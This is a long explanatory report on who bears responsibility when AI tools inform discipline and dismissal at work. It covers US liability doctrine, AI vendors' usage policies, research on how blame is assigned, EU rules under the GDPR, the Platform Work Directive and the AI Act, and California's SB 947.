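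Some applicants are trying a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which entitles people to see and dispute reports that companies compile about them for employers. In January 2026, applicants used it to sue Eightfold AI, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters. If the claim succeeds, applicants could gain a way to check the data behind a score, which the Houston teachers lacked, without having to prove discrimination first.

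### When a supervisor is personally liable

Workday's main defence in California relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the federal appeals court for the western states held that employees cannot sue individual supervisors under Title VII. The court reasoned partly that Congress had exempted very small employers to spare them the cost, so it was unlikely to have wanted individual supervisors to pay. Judge Lin held that this concern does not extend to a corporation that sells software.

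Most other federal courts also protect supervisors from personal liability under Title VII, but some other laws do reach them:

- The Family and Medical Leave Act defines an employer to include anyone who acts in the employer's interest towards an employee. Many courts therefore allow claims against individual supervisors.
- A law from 1866, usually called Section 1981, forbids race discrimination in contracts. Courts commonly allow claims under it against individuals who took part in the discrimination.
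- The law that protects members of the armed forces covers people to whom an employer has delegated decisions about staff.

So the analyst's manager may be at more risk than the call-centre manager. If she counted deadlines that fell within his protected medical leave, the analyst might sue her personally, and in many courts he would not need to prove that she meant to punish him for being ill. Saying that the chatbot left out the leave would not help her much.

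### A biased report behind an unbiased decision

An employer can also be liable when the person who made the decision had no prejudice. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub, a hospital technician, served in the Army Reserve, and two supervisors resented the time it took. One gave him a written warning in January 2004. In April, the other told Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, that he had violated it. Buck, whom nobody accused of bias, read his personnel file and dismissed him. Staub said the first supervisor had invented the accusation behind the warning, but Buck never asked that supervisor about it.

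Lawyers call this a cat's paw case, after a fable attributed to Aesop in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire, then eats them while the cat is left with a burned paw. A jury awarded Staub $57,640, but an appeals court overturned the award because Buck had relied on more than the supervisors' advice (Employer Law Report, 2011). The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*.

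Under the Court's test, as described by the law firm Proskauer, an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of prejudice, intends the act to cause a dismissal or similar harm, and the act is a "proximate cause" (a sufficiently direct cause) of that harm. The case arose under the law protecting members of the armed forces, but lower courts have applied the same reasoning to Title VII.

Justice Alito wanted to protect employers that investigate independently before deciding. Troutman's *After "Cat's Paw" Case, Employers May Still Land On Their Feet* explains that the majority refused to make such an investigation an automatic defence. An investigation helps the employer if it shows that the dismissal was justified without the biased report. If the investigator starts from the report and never tests it, the report can still be a cause of the dismissal. Buck read the file, but it contained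 the disputed warning.

This gives employers a strong reason to check a warning when it enters the file. If the warning contains a false statement, even a careful person can take it as evidence months later and make the wrong decision.

### Outputs without a motive

An AI output does not satisfy the first two conditions in *Staub*, because they require prejudice and intent on the part of a person. The doctrine can still apply when a prejudiced person acts through the software.

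Suppose a company's score combines a supervisor's rating (40%) with measured results (60%) on a scale from 1 to 5, and human resources dismisses anyone who scores below 3. An employee's results are worth 3, and a fair supervisor would rate her 4:

- With the fair rating, her score is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4, and she keeps her job.
- With a 2 from a supervisor who wants her gone because of her religion, it is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, and she loses it.

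The supervisor supplies the motive and intent, and the software only passes on their effect. The employer would have a better defence if the employee's measured results had been worth 2, because even the fair rating would have left her at 2.8. Intent would be harder to prove against a supervisor who did not know that the rating fed into dismissals.

A hostile supervisor can type an unfair account of an employee into a chatbot and ask for a formal report, and the draft may read as calm and balanced. A human resources manager who would have been suspicious of an angry email has less reason to question the report. The prompt would be the best evidence of what happened, if someone kept it.

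*Staub* fits poorly when no prejudiced person is involved, such as when software has learned from old reviews to score women lower. Chang cites *Staub* by analogy to suggest that a biased input which drives a decision remains unlawful even if a person approves the decision. The case supports part of that claim, since it shows that a later human decision need not break the chain of causation, but it does not show what could replace the missing motive. An employer's knowledge that a tool disadvantages women may be evidence of intent, but American courts generally require proof that the employer acted because of the disadvantage and not merely despite it.

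A worker in that position would usually have to claim disparate impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which Chang also cites, the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot excuse a discriminatory step in a selection process by balancing the final result. Suppose software considers 100 women and 100 men for promotion and passes 40 women and 60 men to the managers, who then promote 12 of each. The 60 women the software excluded can still challenge it, even though the managers promoted equal numbers of women and men.

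Such claims need figures for a whole group, which one dismissed employee rarely has. Government help has also become less likely. In January 2025 the federal discrimination agency withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and that April the president signed an executive order directing agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The law has not changed, so workers can still sue, but they have to find lawyers and data themselves.

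### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of employers

The companies that supply the underlying AI models also set conditions. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules that took effect on 12 November 2026. An earlier update had limited the safeguards for high-risk uses to output that reaches consumers, which left it unclear whether they covered a manager assessing her own staff. The current *Usage Policy* resolves this by covering recommendations on hiring, promotion, shifts and pay, as well as "evaluating a worker's performance or behavior", which includes discipline and dismissal.

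For these uses, someone with relevant training or experience, and the authority to change the recommendation, must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it. That person "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision. The employer must also tell the worker that it used AI. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for promotions.

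The policy exempts internal drafting that is not itself the recommendation, and carrying out a decision a person has already made. A call-centre manager who listens to the calls, decides on a warning and then asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to word it therefore appears to fall outside the rules. If she asks Claude whether the employee deserves a warning, the rules apply and she has to disclose that use. Her dated notes would again be the best way to tell which she did.

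Another exception covers fixed rules that a model applies without judging the individual. Amazon's 2019 table, which prescribed dismissal for two unexplained hours in a day, might qualify if a model only looked up the penalty. A rigid rule could then be applied without the review required for a more flexible recommendation, though someone would still have to judge whether the worker's explanations were good enough.

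OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are much shorter on this point. They forbid automating high-stakes actions "without human review" in areas that include employment. They do not specify who must review, how thoroughly or with what authority, or require the employer to tell the worker. A hurried reviewer could probably satisfy them. Both companies' policies ban using their models to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban matters in call centres.

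Anthropic's policy assigns responsibility to the qualified person. OpenAI's business terms assign it to the customer, the company that signed the contract, which is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking them. That wording dates back to 2023. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts a share of the responsibility in these passages.

Such policies are promises between a supplier and its customer, so a dismissed worker would normally have no right to enforce them, though the worker's lawyer might use a breach as evidence of carelessness. The supplier can suspend or close an account, but it would find it hard to learn how long a manager spent on a review. The policies also cannot decide who is liable, because a court applies the law to what each party did, regardless of how the supplier and customer described it in their contract.

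### Who people blame

A manager risks more than legal liability for a mistake. Colleagues and superiors also judge whose fault it was, and a manager they blame can miss a promotion without any court being involved. In four experiments with 1,801 participants, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people blamed the human more than the machine.

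Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation then blamed the team for a mistake, without indicating which member had made it. Participants rated how responsible the employee was using sliders from 0 to 100. They imagined being the employee in some versions and judged from outside in others.

| Mistake | Who judged | Paired with a colleague | Paired with an AI |
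|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (experiment 1) | The employee | 41 | 48 |
| Falsified client finances (experiment 2) | An observer | 51 | 65 |
| Wrong file numbers (experiment 2) | An observer | 54 | 65 |
| Loans clients could not afford (experiment 3) | The employee | 48 | 59 |
| Discriminatory lending (experiment 4) | An observer | 55 | 64 |
| Discriminatory lending (experiment 4) | The employee | 45 | 56 |

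(Rounded averages. The paper gives the AI figure for falsified finances as both 64.59 and 65.59, and its other calculations fit the lower one.)

The employee's share of the responsibility rose by 7 to 13 points when the partner was an AI, and the seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. People even assigned more responsibility to themselves. Opinions also varied much more when the partner was an AI. Most observers split the responsibility roughly evenly between two human colleagues, but in the case of the falsified finances, their answers were spread about twice as widely with an AI. A manager therefore can't predict how a particular superior will divide the blame.

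Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy, because people see an AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to do otherwise. In the second experiment, the employee's share of responsibility rose by 12 points on average, and perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of them. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to justify their earlier answers. The experiments found no sign that the effect arose because AI threatened people's self-worth, or that it depended on whether they thought an AI has a mind.

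The scenarios were imaginary, so nobody's job was at stake, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. Real managers have stronger reasons to deflect blame. The Australian owner tried to deflect it by saying that ChatGPT had garbled his meaning, but the tribunal did not accept his explanation.

The sliders in the later experiments also ran only from the employee to the partner, so participants could not assign any responsibility to the bank that created the team or the company that built the AI. Much real discussion of a mistake similarly leaves out the employer and the vendor. If people ask only whether the manager or the chatbot was at fault, the manager will usually get most of the blame, perhaps rightly, but nobody will ask why she had 40 cases that afternoon.

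### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person closest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control. Blaming this person protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practiced because of automation. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that explaining the crash only by those errors leaves out how the system's design made them more likely.

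Reviewers of flags can end up in the same position without any emergency. Suppose a manager has four hours a week to review 40 flags, and a proper investigation takes 30 minutes. She can investigate only eight, but she signs all 40 outcomes. If one of the other 32 turns out to be wrong, a disciplinary panel could easily find that she signed without checking and look no further. But whoever set the four hours ensured that 80% of the flags would go unchecked.

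Anthropic's policy could contribute to this problem. It makes the reviewer responsible and requires that she have authority to change a recommendation, but it does not specify how much time she needs. An employer could name her as the qualified person, give her six minutes and claim to comply, although Anthropic could cite the word "meaningfully" to disagree.

Not every manager who signs something false should be excused. A manager who had one flag to review, a free afternoon and full access to the calls had real control, and she deserves most of the blame if she didn't listen to any of them. Before blaming a reviewer, an employer should establish whether she had the time, information and authority to find the mistake.

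### Dividing the duties

The same consideration suggests how to divide responsibility in advance. Each party should answer for what it controls.

| Party | Duties | Evidence that it carried them out |
|---|---|---|
| The manager who decides | Investigate the flag, hear the worker, choose the response and give reasons; object if she lacks the time or authority to do this | Dated notes, the records she opened, the worker's answer |
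| The employer | Set realistic caseloads and targets, give managers the power to drop a case, test the system and its reviewers, and correct errors for everyone affected | Caseload figures, test results, the number and reasons of overrides |
| The vendor | State what the system measures and how often it errs, show the data behind each flag, and report and repair faults | Error rates from tests, fault reports, a way to recheck a score |

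The supplier of a general-purpose model has a smaller role than a vendor that sells a product for scoring staff. The supplier doesn't know the job, the target or the worker, but it can describe what its model does badly and act on reports of misuse. The vendor that builds a scoring product on that model has chosen how to use it and should answer for how well it scores staff.

Three versions of the call-centre case show how the division works. In each, the employee receives a warning she did not deserve.

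1. The software counted correctly, but the company had sent her the longest complaints. The manager had time to listen to the calls and did not. The manager is mainly at fault.
2. The facts are the same, but the manager had six minutes and no access to the recordings. The employer is mainly at fault, unless she never mentioned the problem.
3. A fault in the vendor's software left out every call longer than 20 minutes. The vendor is mainly at fault, and the employer shares the blame if it never compared the count with a sample of calls.

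Critics can reply that dividing responsibility this way lets each party blame another. Nyilasy and colleagues open their paper with an invented example in which an audit finds that a bank's lending team has been rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. The loan officer says she followed the workflow, the vendor says its model only recommended outcomes, and the compliance unit cannot find a single action that caused the harm. All of this could be true, and the rejected applicants would still have nobody to seek redress from. A rule that made one party responsible for everything would be cruder but harder to evade.

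It is best to divide duties among the manager, employer and vendor, but make the employer fully answerable to the worker. In all three versions, the employer should have to explain, correct and compensate without first proving who was at fault. It can then recover money from the vendor under their contract, or deal with the manager, but the worker should not have to wait for that separate dispute to end. The duties in the table also differ in kind, so one party's failure does not excuse another's. For example, leaving long calls out of the count and not asking the employee about April were separate failures, and blaming someone for one does not account for the other.

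This answer works less well where the employer has no legal duty to correct an honest mistake, as in most of the United States. There, the employee depends on company policy, a union agreement or a manager willing to take her side. The answer also depends on the manager being able to object safely. EU law protects some reviewers who override a system, but elsewhere a manager who reports that six minutes is too little may get a worse performance review.

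## European Union rules on human decisions about workers

EU law protects reviewers who override a system only if they work for digital labour platforms, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing apps. These platforms are also subject to the EU's strictest rule on human decisions, which allows only a human to close a worker's account. No EU law sets such an absolute rule for dismissal from an ordinary job. An office worker has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, national dismissal law and, from December 2027, the employment rules in the AI Act.

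### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone. A ruling about loans has made it less certain that an employer can avoid the article by sending a score to a manager who makes the final choice. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the results to banks. An applicant whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

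The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, rejected that argument. It held that producing a score is an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, explains that the dispute was mainly about whether a score could be a decision, since SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically and refusing a loan clearly has a serious enough effect. The court relied on the German judges' description of how banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

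The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as having made a decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would have had no duty to explain it. Houston's teachers faced a similar problem with the school district and its vendor.

Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, considers the ruling relevant to employment too in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. Suppose two companies use the same software to score their staff, and each has 60 people below the software's threshold. Managers at the first company dismiss 57 of them, while managers at the second talk to all 60 and dismiss 12. A worker at the first company has a good argument that the software made the decision when it produced the score, even though a manager signed each letter, but a worker at the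 second has almost no basis for that argument.

The issue is whether the managers relied on the score, and the 57 dismissals do not settle it, because managers who investigated every case might also have agreed with a very accurate system. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. An employer with such figures would still need good records of its managers' investigations to explain them.

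If the score counts as the decision, the employer needs one of Article 22's exceptions. Consent will rarely work, because data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Automation is also hard to justify as necessary for a contract when a manager could decide instead. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

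The ruling may change less for vendors. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling places the duty to comply on the credit agency as well as the lender. But that agency, SCHUFA, scores people for its own business. A vendor that runs software on an employer's instructions normally processes the data on the employer's behalf, so the main duty stays with the employer. The ruling would apply more directly to a vendor that built its own database of workers and sold scores from it to many companies.

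### What platforms must do

The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) avoids much of this argument because it covers systems that "take or support" decisions. A platform cannot escape its duties by showing that a person was involved. Most of the rules on software also protect self-employed people.

Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. There is no exception for consent or for the needs of the contract. The list does not include setting pay or offering individual jobs, so software can still do both unless the effect is as bad as losing the account. If an app cuts a courier's offers from 24 a shift to four, the courier keeps the account but loses most of the income, and could fairly call that equivalent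 harm, but a cut to 22 would be very hard to describe that way.

Article 10(2) requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the software. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing that job. For example, if a reviewer restores 30 of 100 suspended accounts while her colleagues restore five, her manager may not punish her for the difference. The manager could still claim to have punished her for working too slowly, so she would need evidence of the real reason.

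These conditions apply to staff with "the function of oversight and evaluation", while the paragraph on account closures requires only "a human being". A platform might therefore try to keep a small, well-trained oversight team and leave closures to junior staff with three minutes per case. A court could rule that someone who merely confirms a closure has not taken the decision, as the Amsterdam judges held about symbolic review at Uber. National laws would be safer if they required the same authority and protection for staff who decide closures as for oversight staff.

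Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. These evaluations could reveal a bias that no reviewer would notice in a single case. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a decision that breached someone's rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or switching it off.

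Article 11 sets out what the worker can demand:

- An explanation, oral or written, of any decision that software took or supported.
- A contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons.
- Written reasons for the most serious decisions, including a closed account or a refusal to pay for work, no later than the day they take effect.
- A review on request, with a specific written reply within two weeks.
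- Correction of a decision that infringed the worker's rights or, if that is impossible, compensation.

As first published, the directive oddly requires a platform to correct a decision within two weeks of adopting it, but to reply to a worker's request for review within two weeks of the request. If a platform closes an account on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 11 March, the correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 25 March. It would help if national laws specified which date starts the correction period.

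The larger weakness is that Articles 10 and 11 do not require the platform to hear the worker before it decides. A courier who asks for a review on the day the account closes may spend two weeks without income from the app, even if one question beforehand would have cleared up the matter. Article 7 bans platforms from using software to infer a worker's health or emotional state, so if an injury has slowed a courier down, the platform will probably learn this only by asking.

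Article 11 also excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. These workers still have the right to have a human decide whether to close their account.

### Four countries on time

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by the day before the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three.

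About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. On 1 December, only about half of the other 24 countries were debating a bill. A directive binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, a courier there generally cannot enforce the new rights against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this helps only where a suitable law exists. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take governments that do not to court.

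### The AI Act's employment rules

The AI Act covers ordinary workplaces as well as platforms, but it regulates AI systems more than individual decisions. According to a summary by FEPS, a progressive think tank in Brussels, its high-risk category includes AI used for decisions on promotion or termination, for allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or characteristics, and for monitoring or evaluating their performance.

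Not every flag comes from such a system. The act defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce an output, so a program that follows a fixed rule, such as alerting a manager when closed queries fall by a fifth, probably falls outside it, even though the employee receives the same warning. The act also has an exemption for AI that only does minor work, such as improving something a person has already finished. A chatbot that polishes a warning the manager wrote might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, for example by using their data to evaluate their performance at work.

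Whether the act classes a system as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A company that uses a general chatbot to judge which employees to dismiss may therefore have given it a new, high-risk purpose. If so, the act treats the company as the system's provider, which has far heavier testing and documentation duties than an ordinary user. Few managers who ask a chatbot whom to dismiss will realize this.

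Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Whoever does this must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 sets out the duties of the organisations that use it. An employer must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
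- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, if it controls them and data protection law allows it;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work;
- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

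*Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes employers' duties more briefly as informing workers and ensuring human oversight. It omits the duty on input data, which might have helped the call-centre employee. If the software is high-risk AI and her employer feeds it a count of closed queries that doesn't reflect how long they take, she could argue that the data is not relevant to how hard she worked. But the briefing is right that employers have fewer obligations than providers, and none of the duties in Article 26 requires a person to make the decision. A system could dismiss someone while supervised by a trained employee who could stop it, and Article 22 would be the main obstacle in EU law. The act also lacks the directive's protection for reviewers who override the software.

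Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. When a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects someone, they can ask the employer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it partly addresses the problem faced by the fourth Uber driver, who was left without an explanation of the software.

Employers were due to start complying with Article 26 on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed the high-risk employment rules to 2 December 2027, after the Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably be of little use before then. A ban on employers using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

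### A courier and an office worker

Suppose one vendor supplies software to a delivery platform and an insurance company, both in a country that has adopted the directive. The software flags a courier who makes 16 deliveries a shift when others make 24, and an office worker who settles 20 claims a week when her colleagues settle 30. Each is a third below the norm, and the software has been assigning the courier the longest trips and the office worker the most complicated claims.

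| | Courier | Office worker today | Office worker from December 2027, if the software is high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must decide to end the work | A human being | A person, unless an exception in Article 22 applies | No change, but a competent person must oversee the software |
| Whom the company must tell about the software | The courier by the first working day, and workers' representatives before use | The worker, under general data protection rules | The worker and her representatives, before use |
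| What explanation the worker can get | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect | The software's logic, if it decided alone | Also the role of the AI, even if a manager decided |
| Who may contest the decision | The courier or, where national law allows, a representative, with a written reply within two weeks | The worker, under national employment law, or under data protection law if the software decided alone | No change |

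The courier can ask the contact person about the long trips and get a written reply. If the insurer dismisses the office worker after a manager has looked at her score, she can invoke Article 22 only if she shows that the manager's involvement was symbolic or that the insurer relied strongly on the score. The best evidence would be how often the insurer dismisses people with low scores, but only the insurer has those figures.

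The claims handler is not necessarily worse off overall than the self-employed courier. Most EU countries require a valid reason for dismissing an employee, and a labour court can ask whether her claims were harder than her colleagues'. A self-employed courier usually lacks that protection, and the directive partly makes up for this. Her position is less favourable before dismissal. If the insurer gives her a warning or worse assignments because of the score, national law may offer little protection, while the courier can demand an explanation of any software-supported decision that significantly affects them.

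### Britain's looser rule and the EU's proposed change

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR generally bans decisions with serious effects that are made by software alone. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced this article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a company may generally make such decisions, but it must inform the person, let them give their side, provide human intervention if they ask and let them contest the result.

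A stricter rule protects sensitive data, including health data. A company needs explicit consent or narrow legal grounds before software alone may use such data to make a serious decision. For someone like the analyst who missed two deadlines on medical leave, the stricter rule applies if the software uses his sickness record. If it counts only the missed deadlines, the looser rule probably applies, even though the count is misleading because it leaves out his illness.

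British employment law still limits this freedom. An employer that left the whole decision to software would struggle to convince a tribunal that it genuinely believed an employee was guilty of misconduct. The UK government's consultation *Make Work Pay* (2026), which ran from July to September 2026, asked whether monitoring at work needs further rules, but it does not commit the government to any.

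The EU may loosen its own ban, though by less. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. An employer could then argue more easily that automated shift planning, or even automated discipline, is necessary for an employment contract. Workers would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The proposal is separate from the amendments that delayed the AI Act's duties. The current Article 22 applies unless Parliament and the national governments agree to change it.

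### A law for all workers

The European Parliament wants rules like those for platform workers to cover all workers. On 17 December 2025, it voted 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law on algorithmic management, according to its *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* reports that Parliament wants humans to always make decisions about hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, changes in pay and disciplinary action. Disciplinary action would include warnings, which the Platform Work Directive does not mention.

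The Commission's reply in March 2026 was vague, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. The Commission had already listed the subject among the areas a planned Quality Jobs Act might cover, in a consultation of unions and employers that began in December 2025. In July 2026, it promised a proposal by the end of the year, with more transparent and "human-centred" automated decisions among the aims (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). According to Aloisi and De Stefano's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), the commissioner in charge hoped to have the proposal adopted in early December. As of 5 December, there was no sign that the Commission had adopted it.

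Trade unions want the act to be binding. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) called for legislation in January and for rules based on a "human in control" principle in July. Its general secretary, Esther Lynch, said that promising to enforce existing rules or raise awareness "just does not cut it", as quoted by industriAll Europe.

The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano make the most specific case for a new law. They argue that software can comply fully with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. Their proposals include an enforceable right to independent human review, a duty to suspend harmful systems and a rule that employers remain responsible for software they buy. They also want unions to bargain over a system's design, because telling workers about it shortly before installation gives them no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in three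 German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains.

Employers' organisations think there is enough law already. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, joined other business groups in asking Parliament to reject the recommendations, calling the existing framework "world-leading" and "comprehensive". BDA (2026), the confederation of German employers, complains that too many EU laws regulate AI at work. The employers' federation BusinessEurope would rather simplify the rules for platforms. According to Agence Europe's *BusinessEurope calls on EU co-legislators to freeze transposition of Pay Transparency Directive*, it proposes merging the definitions of monitoring systems and decision-making systems.

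The employers are right that the rules overlap. A delivery platform that uses AI will have to comply with the GDPR, the directive and the AI Act, which describe human oversight in three different ways. It is also reasonable to see how the AI Act works before adding to it. But the Act's employment duties do not apply for another year, so employers cannot yet cite them as protection for workers. Even when those duties apply, the office worker will have no EU right to have a manager review her warning. A short rule that a person with authority must decide on discipline and dismissal, and must hear the worker first, would fill that gap without a new system of audits and paperwork.

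Workers would probably wait years for it. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. On the same timetable, a proposal made this month would apply to office workers from the end of 2031.

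## California's law on discipline and dismissal by automated systems

From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The rule comes from SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It protects employees of public bodies and of companies of any size, but not self-employed couriers and drivers, so its coverage is almost the reverse of that of the EU's Platform Work Directive. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States.

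### The veto of SB 7

McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, passed both houses in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). It would have made employers tell workers and job applicants about a system before using it as well as afterwards. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October and gave three main reasons:

- The bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools.
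- It barred employers from using customer ratings as a system's main input, although such ratings can help to reward good work.
- New regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency would partly cover discipline and dismissal, and Newsom wanted to see how well they worked first.

The third reason was the weakest. Newsom said the regulations would help workers understand how software uses their data, which is different from having a person check a dismissal. The regulations were also only three weeks old. Newsom signed SB 947 less than a year later, so its narrower wording probably influenced his decision more than any evidence about the regulations. SB 947 does not require notice before use, set rules for job applicants or ban customer ratings.

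### From "assist" to "primarily relies"

The first draft of SB 947, from February 2026, required an independent investigation whenever a system's output helped an employer make a disciplinary decision. In this respect it was stricter than SB 7, the bill Newsom had vetoed. According to the Senate labor committee's analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the requirement treated a system that informed 1% of a decision like one that informed 99%. The coalition added that SB 7 had required a review of other evidence only where the employer "primarily relied on" the system.

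| Version of SB 947 | What triggered the review | What the reviewer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The output assisted the decision | Investigate independently and compile supporting information |
| 22 April 2026 | The employer primarily relied on the output | The same |
| 21 August 2026, later signed | The same | Corroborate the decision, possibly with the system's own data |

The April change answered a fair objection that, under the first draft, a manager who glanced at a dashboard and then spent a week investigating might have needed someone to start a second investigation. The August change is harder to defend because it weakened the review of the decisions in which software matters most. After both changes, McNerney's office still told the public that the bill covered systems that "assist" in such decisions.

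The August amendments also removed independent contractors and the closing of platform accounts from the bill's coverage, and deleted a ban on basing employment decisions on predictions of a worker's behaviour. One amendment that month helped workers. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The Uber drivers had trouble in court partly because they could not see how the company had reached its decisions.

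### The employer's duties

The enacted text sets out the following duties for decisions on discipline and dismissal:

1. The employer may not rely solely on a system.
2. If it relies primarily on a system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision.
3. If it cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, it may not use that output for the decision.
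4. When it announces a decision that relied primarily on a system, it must give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must disclose that reliance and confirm that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.
5. The notice must name a way to contact a human who can provide more information.
6. If the employee asks, the employer must give her a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used.

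The third duty lets a reviewer block the use of an output she finds misleading, even by her superior, though he may still dismiss the employee on other evidence. But a reviewer who hardly looks at the output will not find it misleading. The law sets no minimum for her time, training or independence, so she may be the manager who wants to dismiss the employee. It forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights, allege a violation or help with enforcement. That may not cover a reviewer who rejects many outputs, whereas the EU directive expressly protects platform staff who override a system.

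The employer also does not have to hear from the employee before deciding. The notice comes with the decision, and interviews are only one optional source of corroboration. After the notice, the call-centre employee could ask for a description of her data and learn that the software recorded 38 closed queries a day in March and 29 in April. An earlier draft would have given her the corroborating evidence, the vendor's name and a copy of the last 12 months of data, in which she might have found the long complaints.

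An employer may not use an automated system, however little it relies on it, to break employment, safety or civil rights laws, to infer a protected characteristic such as religion or disability, or to predict that someone will exercise a legal right and punish them for it. A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement, but only if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management. The law also exempts some uses that federal rules or contracts require in defence and aircraft development.

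### Corroborating an output with its own data

The enacted text lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data that the system collected or used to reach its output. The reviewer may instead use evaluations, personnel files, work samples, peer reviews or interviews. Four weeks after the signing, the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions wrongly told employers in *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) that the reviewer must use information from outside the system.

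The difference can be large. Suppose the 98 wrong flags in the call-centre company have these causes:

| Why the flag is wrong | Number of flags | Would the data behind the flag reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software miscalculated the fall | 10 | Yes |
| The record is faulty, for example because the counter skipped long calls | 28 | Usually not |
| The record is right, but the cause was leave, illness or harder complaints | 60 | Usually not |

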